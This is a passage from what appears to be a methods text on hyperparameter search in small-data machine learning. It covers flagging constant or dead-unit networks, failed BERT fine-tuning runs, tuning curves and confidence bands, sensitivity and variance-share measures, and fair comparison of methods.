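| Comparison with a constant | Training loss, against the loss from predicting the mean or the class shares | Also flags weak networks that are not constant |
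| Correlation | Correlation between predictions and targets | Undefined only if the output is exactly constant |
| Dead units | Share of hidden units that output zero on every training example | Working networks can have many |

We can choose the cut-off for relative spread by bounding how much a network can improve on predicting the mean of the targets. Let r be the relative spread and ρ the correlation between predictions and targets. If the predictions have the same mean as the targets, their mean squared error is (1 − 2ρr + r²) times the variance of the targets. Always predicting the mean gives an error equal to that variance, so the network reduces the error by the fraction 2ρr − r², which is never more than 2r. A network with a relative spread of 0.001 can therefore reduce the error by at most 0.2%, so it can reasonably be counted as constant.

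In classification, a constant network gives every example the same predicted probabilities, so it helps to check these as well as the predicted classes. If 95% of patients are healthy, a useful network may give every patient less than a 50% chance of being ill, and so predict only one class, while still ranking the ill patients above most healthy ones.

Comparing validation accuracy with the larger class's share of the examples is a poor test on a small dataset. If 12 of 20 validation examples belong to the larger class, a network whose true accuracy is 70% has a 23% chance of getting 12 or fewer right and looking like a failure. Training loss is a better guide, because the question is only whether the network has learned anything.

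A correlation divides by the standard deviation of the predictions, so it is undefined when a network's output is exactly constant. Some software skips undefined values when averaging, which removes the worst networks from the average without warning. Checking for undefined correlations also misses many nearly constant networks, because differences in the last decimal places are enough to give a defined rank correlation. On one task, Nagarsekar and colleagues found that all 20 networks chosen by a curvature measure had predictions with a standard deviation below 10⁻⁶, but the rank correlation was undefined for only 16 of them.

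Definitions of a dead unit vary. Nagarsekar and colleagues required an output of exactly zero on every example in a fixed subset of the training data. *N-ReLU* (2025) counts a unit as dead if its mean activation is below 10⁻⁵, which would include a unit that responds weakly to a few rare inputs. The count also depends on which inputs are used. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the dead share of one layer rose from 20% to 56% late in training on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Most of those units were dead for some classes but active for others, so they still helped tell the classes apart.

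A network with a high share of dead units hasn't necessarily failed, either. In the frozen-encoder study, five agents learned the video game Pong and all finished with scores between +16 and +20, out of a maximum of +21, even though units had died in their first trained layer. Dead units are a reason to check the spread of the predictions, and a report should state the criteria it used for dead units and for low spread.

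### An audit in which collapsed networks won

Nagarsekar and colleagues searched the same ranges of settings on every task, but the rate of collapse differed enormously:

| Task | Constant networks | More than half the units dead |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular tasks (five splits) | 0% | 0% to 2.8% |
| Response to new drugs | 0% | 0.4% |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein) | 0% | 30.1% |
| Amylase (protein) | 24.3% | 76.5% |

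The study tested whether some property of the trained network could be a better selection criterion than validation error. The main candidate was an activity score, roughly the average squared output of the hidden units, with lower values preferred. On Amylase, it beat validation error in all 20 replications and lowered the median test error by 1.39. This result was highly significant in the planned analysis.

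In the typical network selected by the score, 99.8% of the units were dead. The median test error was 1.145, the same as for predicting the training mean. In 14 of the 20 replications, the selected network gave exactly the same prediction for every test variant, so it was useless for deciding which protein variants to make.

They then removed degenerate networks from the pools by several criteria and repeated the comparison:

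| Networks removed before selection | Advantage of the activity score in test error | Replications won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 20 of 20 |
| Constant on the test inputs | 1.39 | 20 of 20 |
| Constant on the training inputs | 0.82 | 19 of 20 |
| More than half the units dead | 0.36 | 14 of 20 |

They counted a network as constant if its output on the test inputs had a standard deviation below 10⁻⁶. After these networks were removed, selecting by the score produced others with about 96% dead units and a standard deviation near 10⁻⁵, which were constant in practice. By the bound above, a network with a standard deviation that small could improve on the mean by at most 0.002%. The advantage became statistically insignificant only with the limit on dead units.

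Nagarsekar and colleagues disclose that they set the exclusion rule after seeing the Amylase result. They chose the limit of one half once, without tuning it, and kept the analysis of the full pools as primary. Still, the rule shrank a typical Amylase pool from 48 networks to 11. Another reasonable limit might have given a different result, which is a good reason to fix the rule in advance.

Their original rule also used predictions on the test inputs, which a practitioner would not have. Using the training inputs instead changed the outcome for only 4 of 59,712 stored networks.

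### Failed fine-tuning runs

Researchers met the same problem when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on small labelled datasets. Fine-tuning continues training from the model's existing weights. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks and changed only the seeds, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. On the three tasks with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, some runs scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. On two of these tasks, the scores formed two clusters, one of failed runs and one of runs that had learned something.

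On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their best run reached 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. That was the highest of 625 scores on 277 validation examples, so it was partly due to luck, and it doesn't show that other seeds failed completely.

Small datasets caused failed runs mainly because training for a fixed number of epochs gave the network fewer updates. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested the common view that small datasets were to blame by cutting three larger training sets to 1,000 examples and running 25 seeds on each. Many more runs failed with the usual three epochs, but only one failed across all three tasks when they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset.

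In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished and the training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.69, the value for guessing between two equally common classes. One cause was that the usual recipe omitted Adam's bias correction, which reduces the first steps. By the standard formula, this omission made the steps about three times too large at the first update and more than six times too large at the tenth.

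Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The table gives their validation scores over 25 seeds. MRPC is a task of recognising paraphrases and CoLA one of recognising grammatical sentences, and each task has its own metric on a scale up to 100:

| Task | Usual recipe: mean (SD) | Usual recipe: best run | New recipe: mean (SD) | New recipe: best run |
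|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

On CoLA, the average score rose by 16.5 points while the best run improved by only 0.7, so reporting only the best run would have hidden almost all of the benefit. The RTE results show that a small standard deviation doesn't always mean training is reliable. With the usual recipe, the average was below the 53% that comes from always giving the most common answer, so the scores were close together partly because so many runs had failed.

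The new recipe largely solved the problem for BERT, but fine-tuning still fails in other settings. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) reports that, on several tasks, some of ten runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds failed, and attributes the failures to training examples with conflicting gradients. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) also found that some runs collapsed to chance performance, and proposes that publishers of a training recipe record how often it failed. Most of the published model descriptions it surveyed list the hyperparameters, and more than half list the seed, but users can't tell from either how likely a new run is to fail.

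Estimating that likelihood takes many seeds. If a configuration fails in 20% of runs, three seeds will all succeed about half the time, and it takes 14 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), which found collapsed runs when training small language models to imitate larger ones, used three to six seeds per setting and reported every one. It concludes that the runs establish that collapse happens, but not how often.

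### Predicting failure early

Failures often show up early. Dodge and colleagues could recognise many failing runs partway through the first of three epochs. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan they found was to start 41 runs, train them all to 30% of the full length, and finish only the 11 most promising.

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, tried to predict whether a run would fail without comparing it to other runs. They trained 23,788 image classifiers of three kinds, including a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, for up to 15 epochs on two datasets. They counted a run as failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy was below a preset level, such as 30% for the feed-forward network on photographs from ten classes, so the failures include weak networks as well as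 constant ones.

Their predictor used the settings and the first five epochs of each run. It ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one at least 99.1% of the time on every combination of network and dataset, but missed 19 of 289 later failures among held-out runs. Most of the missed runs looked reasonable for five epochs, then levelled off just below the required accuracy or collapsed.

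Naik and colleagues deliberately sampled many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so the error rates could differ in an ordinary search. They also never repeated a configuration with a new seed, so unlucky seeds can't be distinguished from bad settings in their results. They recommend using such predictions to advise the person managing the runs and argue against stopping runs automatically.

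A laboratory with 48 configurations can't train a predictor like this, but it probably doesn't need one. For the feed-forward networks, measurements of gradients and weights added very little to the ordinary curves of training loss and accuracy. The laboratory can instead check, with little computation, whether the training loss has fallen below that of a constant prediction. Small networks train in seconds, so it makes sense to flag runs that fail this check and let them finish. A run that starts slowly may recover, and stopping it would make the failure rate look higher than it is.

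### Whether to leave degenerate networks out

One reason to exclude networks with constant output is that they can obscure the effect being studied. Someone studying how width affects accuracy may not want the answer to depend on a few runs that never started learning, especially if a better optimiser setting would have prevented the failure. Another reason is that a practitioner would notice a constant output and train again.

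But dropping failures makes a method look better than it is. Suppose method A reaches 80% accuracy in four runs out of five and 50% in the fifth, while method B always reaches 77%. A's average is 74%, so B is better for anyone who trains once. Dropping the failed run raises A's average to 80%, which makes A appear three points better than B.

If the failure can be detected from the training data, retraining can be part of the method. A then needs 1.25 runs on average and actually achieves 80%. Claiming that figure is fair as long as the report states the rule for retraining and the extra training it requires. Restarting because of a poor validation score is different because it is another way of selecting on validation noise.

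A constant output can also be the best available prediction. By the error formula given earlier, predictions have a higher error than the mean whenever their relative spread is more than twice their correlation with the targets. With a correlation of 0.1 and a relative spread of 0.5, the error is 15% higher than when always predicting the mean.

Something like this happened on Amylase, where the test variants had mutations at different positions from those in the training data. In 18 of 20 replications, none of the networks left after the audit predicted better than the training mean. In the full pools, the network chosen by validation error typically had a test error of 2.54, more than twice that of the mean. Removing the constant networks without reporting this baseline would have hidden how little the inputs helped. The inputs were clearly useful on Hydrophobic Core, where predicting the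 training mean gave an error of 29.8 and the networks chosen by validation error had errors of about 22.9.

Reporting results both with and without degenerate networks shows which conclusions depend on them. The apparent success on Amylase disappeared after the audit. Adding the activity score to validation error made selection worse on Hydrophobic Core both with and without these networks, which makes that finding more believable.

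The count should be broken down by width and depth, because an overall failure rate of 10% could mean occasional failures at every size or near-certain failure in the deepest, narrowest networks. Each combination will have few runs, so it helps to give the number of runs beside each count. If none of 15 runs fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, even if the runs are independent. It also helps to treat undefined correlations as zero when averaging, instead of dropping those networks.

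## Summarising results across all configurations

A search over 48 configurations produces 48 networks, but researchers often publish only one network's score. The other 47 scores show what someone with less computing time or less luck should expect.

### A table by width

The plainest summary lists the test scores of all configurations, grouped by the hyperparameter of interest. This table uses invented numbers for 48 networks on a task where always predicting the larger class gives 60% accuracy:

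| Width | Networks | Worst | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Best | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 60% | 71% | 75% | 78% | 82% | 11 |
| 128 | 12 | 61% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 84% | 12 |
| 256 | 12 | 64% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 85% | 12 |
| 512 | 12 | 60% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 88% | 10 |

No width is best in every column. Width 256 has the highest median, so it is the safest choice for someone training one network with the other settings picked at random. Width 512 produced the best network, but also two of the three networks that failed to beat the constant prediction.

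The same table for each depth–width pair would have only three networks per row, too few for quartiles. A plot with one dot per network works better there, and it also shows when the scores form two clusters with the median in the gap between them. For a continuous hyperparameter such as the learning rate, the score can be plotted against the hyperparameter's value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read such a sensitivity curve. The hyperparameter is easy to set if the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and hard to set if the score changes a lot within a narrow range. Some curves don't include the best value.

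Scoring all 48 networks on the test set is safe only after the selection rule has been applied. Under nested cross-validation, scoring them all requires 47 extra training runs in each of the five outer rounds, or 235 in total with one seed.

Part of the spread in such a table is noise, which affects the best and worst scores more than the median and quartiles. The number of configurations that beat the baseline is also noisy, since a network that is truly no better than the constant prediction will still beat it by chance nearly half the time.

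A table of all 48 configurations is long, and the 2,400 runs from ten splits and five seeds are far too many to print. Researchers can print the summary by width in the paper and release a small file with one row per run, giving the settings, split, seed, validation score, test score and whether the output was constant. Readers can use the file to compute other summaries.

### Ranges that move the median

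A more serious objection is that the median depends on which configurations the researcher chose to include. Suppose someone adds 24 networks of width 2 to the 48 above, and all of them fail. The median of all 72 then falls to the lower quartile of the original 48, between the 12th and 13th worst networks, even though the method and its best network have not changed. Leaving out high learning rates could just as easily raise the median.

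Any summary of a search depends on the ranges searched. Declaring the ranges before training prevents researchers from adjusting them to get a better median. Giving each width its own row lets readers ignore the widths they consider absurd, and releasing the runs lets them recompute every summary for a narrower range.

Results on other datasets can help set the ranges. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, found the best value of each hyperparameter on each of 38 datasets and proposed searching between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values. They still had to choose wider initial ranges by hand.

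### Separating configurations from splits and seeds

The scores in a table vary for three reasons: the configurations differ, some splits suit some configurations better, and seeds add noise. Suppose that every configuration runs on the same S splits with K seeds on each. One can write the score of configuration c on split s with seed k as

y = μ + a_c + b_s + d_cs + e_csk.

Here μ is the overall average, a_c is the advantage that configuration c has on every split, and b_s is how easy split s is for all configurations. The term d_cs is how much split s happens to favour configuration c, and e_csk is the noise from the seed. Since b_s is the same for every configuration, it cancels when one compares them. The variance of the configurations' average scores is then

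σ²_config + σ²_cs/S + σ²_seed/(SK),

where σ²_config, σ²_cs and σ²_seed are the variances of a, d and e. Only the first term reflects real differences between configurations. To estimate it:

1. Average the seeds, so that each configuration has one score per split.
2. From each of these scores, subtract the configuration's average and the split's average, and add the overall average.
3. Square the results, add them up and divide by (C − 1)(S − 1), where C is the number of configurations. This estimates σ²_cs + σ²_seed/K.
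4. Divide that estimate by S and subtract it from the variance of the configurations' averages.

Suppose the averages of 48 configurations over ten splits and five seeds have a standard deviation of 4 points, and step 3 gives 41. The variance due to configurations is 16 − 41/10 = 11.9, so their true standard deviation is about 3.4 points. If the 41 consists of 36 from the splits and 25/5 from the seeds, scores from one split and one seed would have a standard deviation of √(11.9 + 36 + 25) = 8.5 points, and 16% of their variance would come from the configurations.

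If step 4 gives a negative number, the differences between configurations are too small to detect. A positive number can still be partly due to chance, because all ten splits reuse the same 100 examples and a configuration may happen to suit them.

The calculation uses one seed variance for all configurations, which may be wrong for poor ones. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) checked this in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* by retraining eight configurations of an image classifier, ranging from poor to excellent, 128 times each. The variance between seeds was larger for poor configurations and quickly settled to a constant as the configurations improved. It therefore helps to report the seed variance separately for the better and worse halves of the pool.

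### From the median to the tuning curve

A tuning curve gives the expected score of the chosen configuration for each number of configurations tried. This may be more relevant than the median over all configurations to someone tuning a network, who won't deploy an average configuration.

Suppose that random search draws configurations independently, and let F(v) be the probability that one of them gets a validation score of v or less. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n are, so

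P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ.

The expected value of this best score, plotted against n, is the tuning curve. Estimating it takes no new training. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replace F(v) with the share of observed scores that are at most v. If the N observed scores in ascending order are v₁ to v_N, their estimate is the weighted average of the scores with weights

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ for vᵢ.

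This is the average best score when one draws n times from the N observed scores and puts each score back after drawing it.

Researchers ran 50 random hyperparameter trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional network on sentence sentiment classification. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the convolutional network did with more. A paper that compared only the best of 50 trials would have reported that the convolutional network was better, which is wrong for anyone who can run only five.

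Plotting the curve against computing time is fairer when training times differ. Dodge and colleagues did this for three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. The least computationally demanding was best with less than two hours of computing, another was best between about six hours and a day, and the most demanding was best with ten days.

### With or without replacement

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. Drawing with replacement can pick the same score twice, which wastes a try. A real search tries n separate configurations, so they average the best score over all sets of n different observed scores. The weight of vᵢ becomes

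C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

because vᵢ is the best of a set when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 lower scores.

Suppose five configurations have validation scores of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90, and we want to estimate the expected best score from two tries. Sampling with replacement gives these scores weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, for an estimate of 80.6. Sampling without replacement gives weights of 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, for an estimate of 82.0. For five tries, the estimates are 86.3 with replacement and 90.0 without.

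The bias can change which model appears better. In a simulation based on real searches for two document classifiers, Tang and colleagues drew 25 scores for each classifier and estimated the curves. For budgets of 20 to 25 tries, the average estimate with replacement was higher for a feed-forward network than for an LSTM, a network that reads text in order, although the LSTM's true curve was higher.

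*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) replies that an unbiased estimate can still be worse if it varies more. In a simulation with 30 scores, the estimate based on sampling with replacement had the lower mean squared error. In repeated draws of 15 to 30 scores from real searches for two sentiment classifiers, the unbiased estimate more often led to choosing the worse classifier. This test was a hard case for the unbiased estimate because it used the full budget (n = N), where that estimate is the highest observed score.

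The choice between sampling with and without replacement matters little when n is much smaller than N. With N = 48 scores and n = 5 tries, the top score gets a weight of 10.0% with replacement and 10.4% without. With 24 tries, the weights are 40% and 50%, and with 48 tries they are 64% and 100%. As n approaches N, the curve depends so heavily on a few networks that neither estimate is reliable. A report should name the estimator and end the curve well before n reaches N.

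### Confidence bands and how far they reach

A curve can be smooth and still have this unreliability. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials each from the same searches for a feed-forward network and an LSTM. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the feed-forward network after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, and in the other it never did.

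Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores, are unreliable here because the resamples can never contain a score higher than the best one observed. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by the 20th try.

Lourie and colleagues instead start from the distribution of single scores:

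1. Sort the N scores. If scores are continuous, F at the i-th lowest follows a known distribution, Beta(i, N + 1 − i), whatever the network or task.
2. Use these distributions to find a lower and an upper limit for F that hold at every score at once with, say, 80% confidence.
3. Raise both limits to the power n, which gives limits for the best of n tries.
4. Find where each limit reaches one half. These two scores bound the median of the best of n tries.

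They use the median because it is easier to interpret than the mean. Half of all searches do better than the median, and half do worse. At n = 1, the median tuning curve equals the ordinary median of the configurations, so the median in the table by width is the curve's first point. In simulations, the bands contained the whole true curve as often as they should.

The bands also show that a modest search reveals little about longer ones. The median of the best of n tries is the score at which F equals 0.5^(1/n). For eight tries this is the 91.7th percentile, so only the top four of 48 configurations lie above it. For 20 tries, fewer than two do. In their experiments, bounding the curve from above for n tries at 80% confidence took about 6.25n configurations. By that rule, 48 configurations are enough for seven or eight tries, and bounding the curve up to 48 tries would take 300 configurations.

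Small validation sets also invalidate the exact guarantee, which requires continuous scores, because accuracy on 20 examples can take only 21 values. For such scores, Lourie and colleagues suggest bands based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which are wider but still valid. With 48 configurations, these bands extend to only about four tries at 80% confidence.

The other problem is that the bands account only for chance in which configurations the search drew. They treat the validation examples as fixed, so they can be narrow even when a different set of 20 examples would have produced a different curve. Drawing a separate curve for each data split shows this variation. The bands also assume independent draws, so they don't apply to adaptive searches. They are only approximate, and probably too wide, for a balanced design such as the grid and Latin hypercube combination described earlier.

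Assuming a shape for the curve lets one extend it further. Lourie and colleagues argue that the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the hyperparameters near the best configuration. Configurations within δ of the lowest possible loss then fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to δ^(γ/2), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that matter there. Ignoring seed noise, halving the remaining gap to the best loss takes 2^(γ/2) times as many tries, which is 1.4 times for γ = 1 and four times for γ = 4.

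With seed noise added, this formula closely matched the better scores in three searches of 1,024 runs each, including one for an image classifier. When fitted to only 48 of the runs, it gave much narrower bands than the method that assumes no shape. However, it assumes that noise is normally distributed and equally large for all good configurations, which is doubtful when accuracy is measured on 20 examples.

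Another useful summary is the share of configurations that come within a stated distance of the best. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Small-Scale Experiments* for language models with 4 million to 134 million weights. With the smallest model, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and with the largest, 28.1% did. Sixteen random tries with the smallest model therefore have the same 73% chance of including such a configuration as four with the largest. The larger models also had more training data, so these results don't show that widening a network makes it easier to tune on 100 examples.

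### Test scores along the curve

A validation tuning curve never falls, because trying another configuration cannot lower the best score so far. It rises even when all configurations are equally good, due to the inflation described earlier.

Dodge and colleagues deliberately reported no test scores, because they wanted to show how validation results can help in comparing models. With thousands of validation examples that is reasonable, but with 20 or 50 the curve must be accompanied by the test score of the configuration chosen at each budget. The same weights work for this. One sorts the configurations by validation score, as before, and then averages their test scores instead. Suppose the five configurations with validation scores of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 have test scores of 62, 70, 74, 78 and 74:

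| Configurations tried | Expected best validation score | Expected test score of the chosen configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 74.0 |

Going from one try to five gains 15 points on the validation curve but only 2.4 on the test set, and most of the test gain comes from the second try. The slight decline after three tries is overtuning, though on a real test set a decline this small could be noise.

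Researchers should order configurations with tied validation scores by the tie rule, placing the preferred one last so that it counts as the best. If the rule is a random draw, each tied configuration gets the average test score of the tied set. Researchers should also choose the budget they will recommend before they see the test curve. Recommending three tries because the test score peaks there would be tuning on the test set.

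### Sensitivity as a single number

Several measures reduce sensitivity to one number per method or per hyperparameter. Probst and colleagues define tunability as the gain from tuning over a good default. Let R_j(θ) be the expected loss of configuration θ on dataset j, θ* the default, and θ*_j the best configuration for that dataset. The tunability on dataset j is

R_j(θ*) − R_j(θ*_j).

For a single hyperparameter, one tunes only that one and leaves the others at their defaults. The default can be the software's own or the configuration with the lowest average loss over many datasets. This choice matters a great deal, as their results for the area under the ROC curve show:

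| Method | Tunability with the software's defaults | Tunability with the best common defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.006 |

Measured against the software's defaults, the elastic net appears to be the most sensitive method, but almost two-thirds of its gain from tuning came from replacing a poor default. When Probst and colleagues used defaults chosen on separate datasets instead, its tunability was 0.037. The study didn't include neural networks.

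Tunability measures how much tuning can improve on the default, but not how hard that improvement is to find. A method with one good configuration in 1,000 can have the same tunability as a method where half are good. On a small dataset, the best score is also inflated, which makes tunability look higher than it is. Probst and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting a model to a very large number of runs. A researcher with 48 configurations can instead compare the selected network with the default on test data, though the difference may be negative.

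Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method depends on separate tuning for each task. They rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1, and then define

sensitivity = (average over tasks of the best score on each) − (best average score of any single configuration).

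Suppose configuration A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 on both. Tuning each task separately gives an average score of (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The best single configuration is C, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25. Apart from the rescaling, this difference is the average tunability relative to the best common default.

They applied it to PPO, a widely used method for training agents by reward, testing 625 configurations on five simulated robots with 200 runs of each. The versions of PPO that rescale its estimates of how good each action was all performed better than the original when tuned. They were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, so part of their advantage depended on tuning for each robot.

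With only one dataset, this measure is always zero, because the best configuration for that dataset is also the best single configuration. It is also zero if only one configuration in 625 works and it works on every task, even though such a method would be very hard to tune. Adding easy tasks on which every configuration does well can lower the measure, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge. They also left out configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged over the remaining runs, so the measure doesn't include the risk of failure.

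Two methods can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned and the other needs dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the smallest number of hyperparameters that need tuning per task to keep 95% of the fully tuned score.

### Variance shares for each hyperparameter

Functional ANOVA divides the variance of the scores among the hyperparameters. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for analysing a finished search. The analyst fits a model, such as a random forest, that predicts the score from the hyperparameters. Averaging the predictions over all values of the hyperparameters other than the learning rate, for example, gives a curve of predicted score against learning rate. The variance of that curve divided by the total variance is the learning rate's share. Pairs and larger groups of hyperparameters also have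 shares for their joint effects, and *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) explains that all the shares sum to one.

A hyperparameter can matter even if its own share of the variance is small. Suppose narrow networks score 80% with a low learning rate and 70% with a high one, while wide networks score 70% with the low rate and 80% with the high one. Both widths average 75%, and so do both learning rates. Each hyperparameter's own share is therefore zero, and their interaction accounts for all of the variance. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) recommends Shapley effects when hyperparameters interact or are correlated. In this example, Shapley effects would divide the interaction equally, giving each hyperparameter a share of 50%.

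The shares also leave out the size of the effect. A learning rate that explains 90% of the variance is hardly worth tuning if the scores have a standard deviation of half a point. *HyperSHAP* (2025) notes that variance-based importance stays the same if the default is already optimal, whereas tunability falls to zero. The shares don't show which value to use either, a limitation that *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) also criticises.

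A few runs with very high error can dominate the total variance. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few combinations of settings led to such high errors that each hyperparameter alone explained very little of the variance. Restricting the analysis to the best configurations showed more clearly which hyperparameters matter among networks that perform reasonably well.

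Analysing both the full set of configurations and the best ones is even more informative. In *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms*, Bhattacharyya, Vaughan and Nair (2022) trained between 5,184 and 6,912 feed-forward networks on each of four datasets. They used a classical analysis of variance only to rank the effects, because its assumptions were unlikely to hold. When they analysed the best models separately, they found interactions that weren't apparent in the full set.

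On a small dataset, noise also distorts the shares. In the earlier example, only 16% of the variance in single runs came from the configurations. A flexible model fitted to those runs will also fit some of the noise, which then gets counted as an effect of the hyperparameters. It is better to fit the model to averages over splits and seeds, and to report the noise variance next to the shares.

One can also estimate the shares without a fitted model. However, Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* that this takes (d + 2) × n trainings for d hyperparameters and a sample size of n, or 336 trainings with five hyperparameters and n = 48. Their own measure of statistical dependence needs only the 48, and can be focused on the best networks. A rough version compares the learning rates of the ten best networks with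 those of all 48. If the two sets look alike, the learning rate probably matters little within the declared range.

Tuning curves can show whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared a search that tuned a language model's number of training epochs with one that kept the default of three. After adjusting for training time, they found weak evidence that keeping the default was better.

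### Whether a conclusion holds across reasonable choices

Many studies use their scores to support a claim, such as that wide networks do better. Multiverse analysis tests whether the claim still holds under other reasonable decisions. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) takes the method from psychology, where researchers repeat an analysis under every combination of defensible choices.

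The researcher specifies the choices, their ranges and a quantity that expresses the claim, such as the difference in accuracy between two methods. When there are too many combinations to try, Bell and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and use it to choose the runs that most reduce uncertainty across the whole space, whereas ordinary tuning would concentrate on the best region. In a small example with a support vector machine, tuning seemed to show a single good region, but the same number of runs chosen to explore the whole space revealed a long plateau of equally good settings.

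Bell and colleagues used the method to test a claim that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum generalises better than Adam. They trained an image classifier with both optimisers while varying the learning rate and ε, a small constant in Adam. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates and Adam did better at lower ones, and the learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between them. They used the same learning rate for both optimisers in each comparison, although the best rate for each may differ. They conclude that with a suitable learning rate, the choice of optimiser may matter little.

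In a further analysis of whether large batches make networks generalise worse, accuracy held up across three architectures and two of three datasets as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Alone, neither hyperparameter explained more than 3% of the variance, but with interactions included, the figures were 19% and 15%. The analysis used fewer than half of the 224 runs, leaving out nine that failed to converge and 115 that hadn't reached 99% accuracy on the training data, so the result applies only to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

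Researchers still have to choose the search space. Bell and colleagues argue that declaring ranges is more principled than picking single values, and that others can extend the ranges later. Their analyses took 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775. A study of small networks can often run every combination, and many choices can be varied without training new networks. For example, three rules for breaking ties, two rules for excluding constant networks and two performance metrics give 12 analyses of the same stored runs.

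If wide networks perform better in 11 of the 12 analyses, the claim doesn't depend much on those decisions. This does not make it 92% likely to be true, because all 12 analyses use the same 100 examples. If that sample happens to favour wide networks, it can do so in every analysis, and only new data or a sound estimate of the sampling error can reveal this.

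## Comparing methods when both depend on their settings

Researchers who propose a new method usually tune it carefully and often spend less effort tuning the older methods they compare it with. Part of the new method's lead may then come from the extra tuning, even when the methods are compared on a separate test set.

### Unequal budgets, ranges and metrics

Trying more configurations for one method than for another distorts their comparison, just as it does when comparing depths. Suppose methods A and B are equally good. Under the earlier assumptions for 50 validation examples, if A gets 50 configurations and B gets ten, A's selected network will score 3.6 points higher on the validation set on average. About 1.3 points of this lead are real and will carry over to the test set, where a reader will credit them to the method.

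When two methods train at similar speeds, the simplest fair comparison tries the same number of configurations for each. If one takes ten times as long to train, equal computing time may be fairer, and tuning curves can show the comparison at every budget. But equal budgets don't make up for a badly chosen search range. Someone who has used method A for years knows which learning rates suit it, while the range for method B may come from a paper about a different kind of data.

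The choice of metric can also favour one method. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on three independent metrics, at least one metric will show a difference at the 5% significance level 14% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it is still best to name one main metric in advance. Selecting settings by one metric and reporting another can also be unfair. For example, selecting by log loss and reporting accuracy puts a method that gives overconfident probabilities at a disadvantage.

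Each method with its default settings is also worth including in the comparison. Tetko, van Deursen and Godin (2024), in *Be aware of overfitting by hyperparameter optimization!*, found that tuning did not always beat preset hyperparameters on solubility datasets when they used the same statistical measures for both.

### How two honest searches can disagree

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that two reasonable hyperparameter searches can lead to conflicting conclusions. They trained VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers: SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam. When they tuned only the learning rate, as an influential earlier study had done, Adam had the lowest test accuracy. When they also tuned Adam's constant ε, all three optimisers did about equally well.

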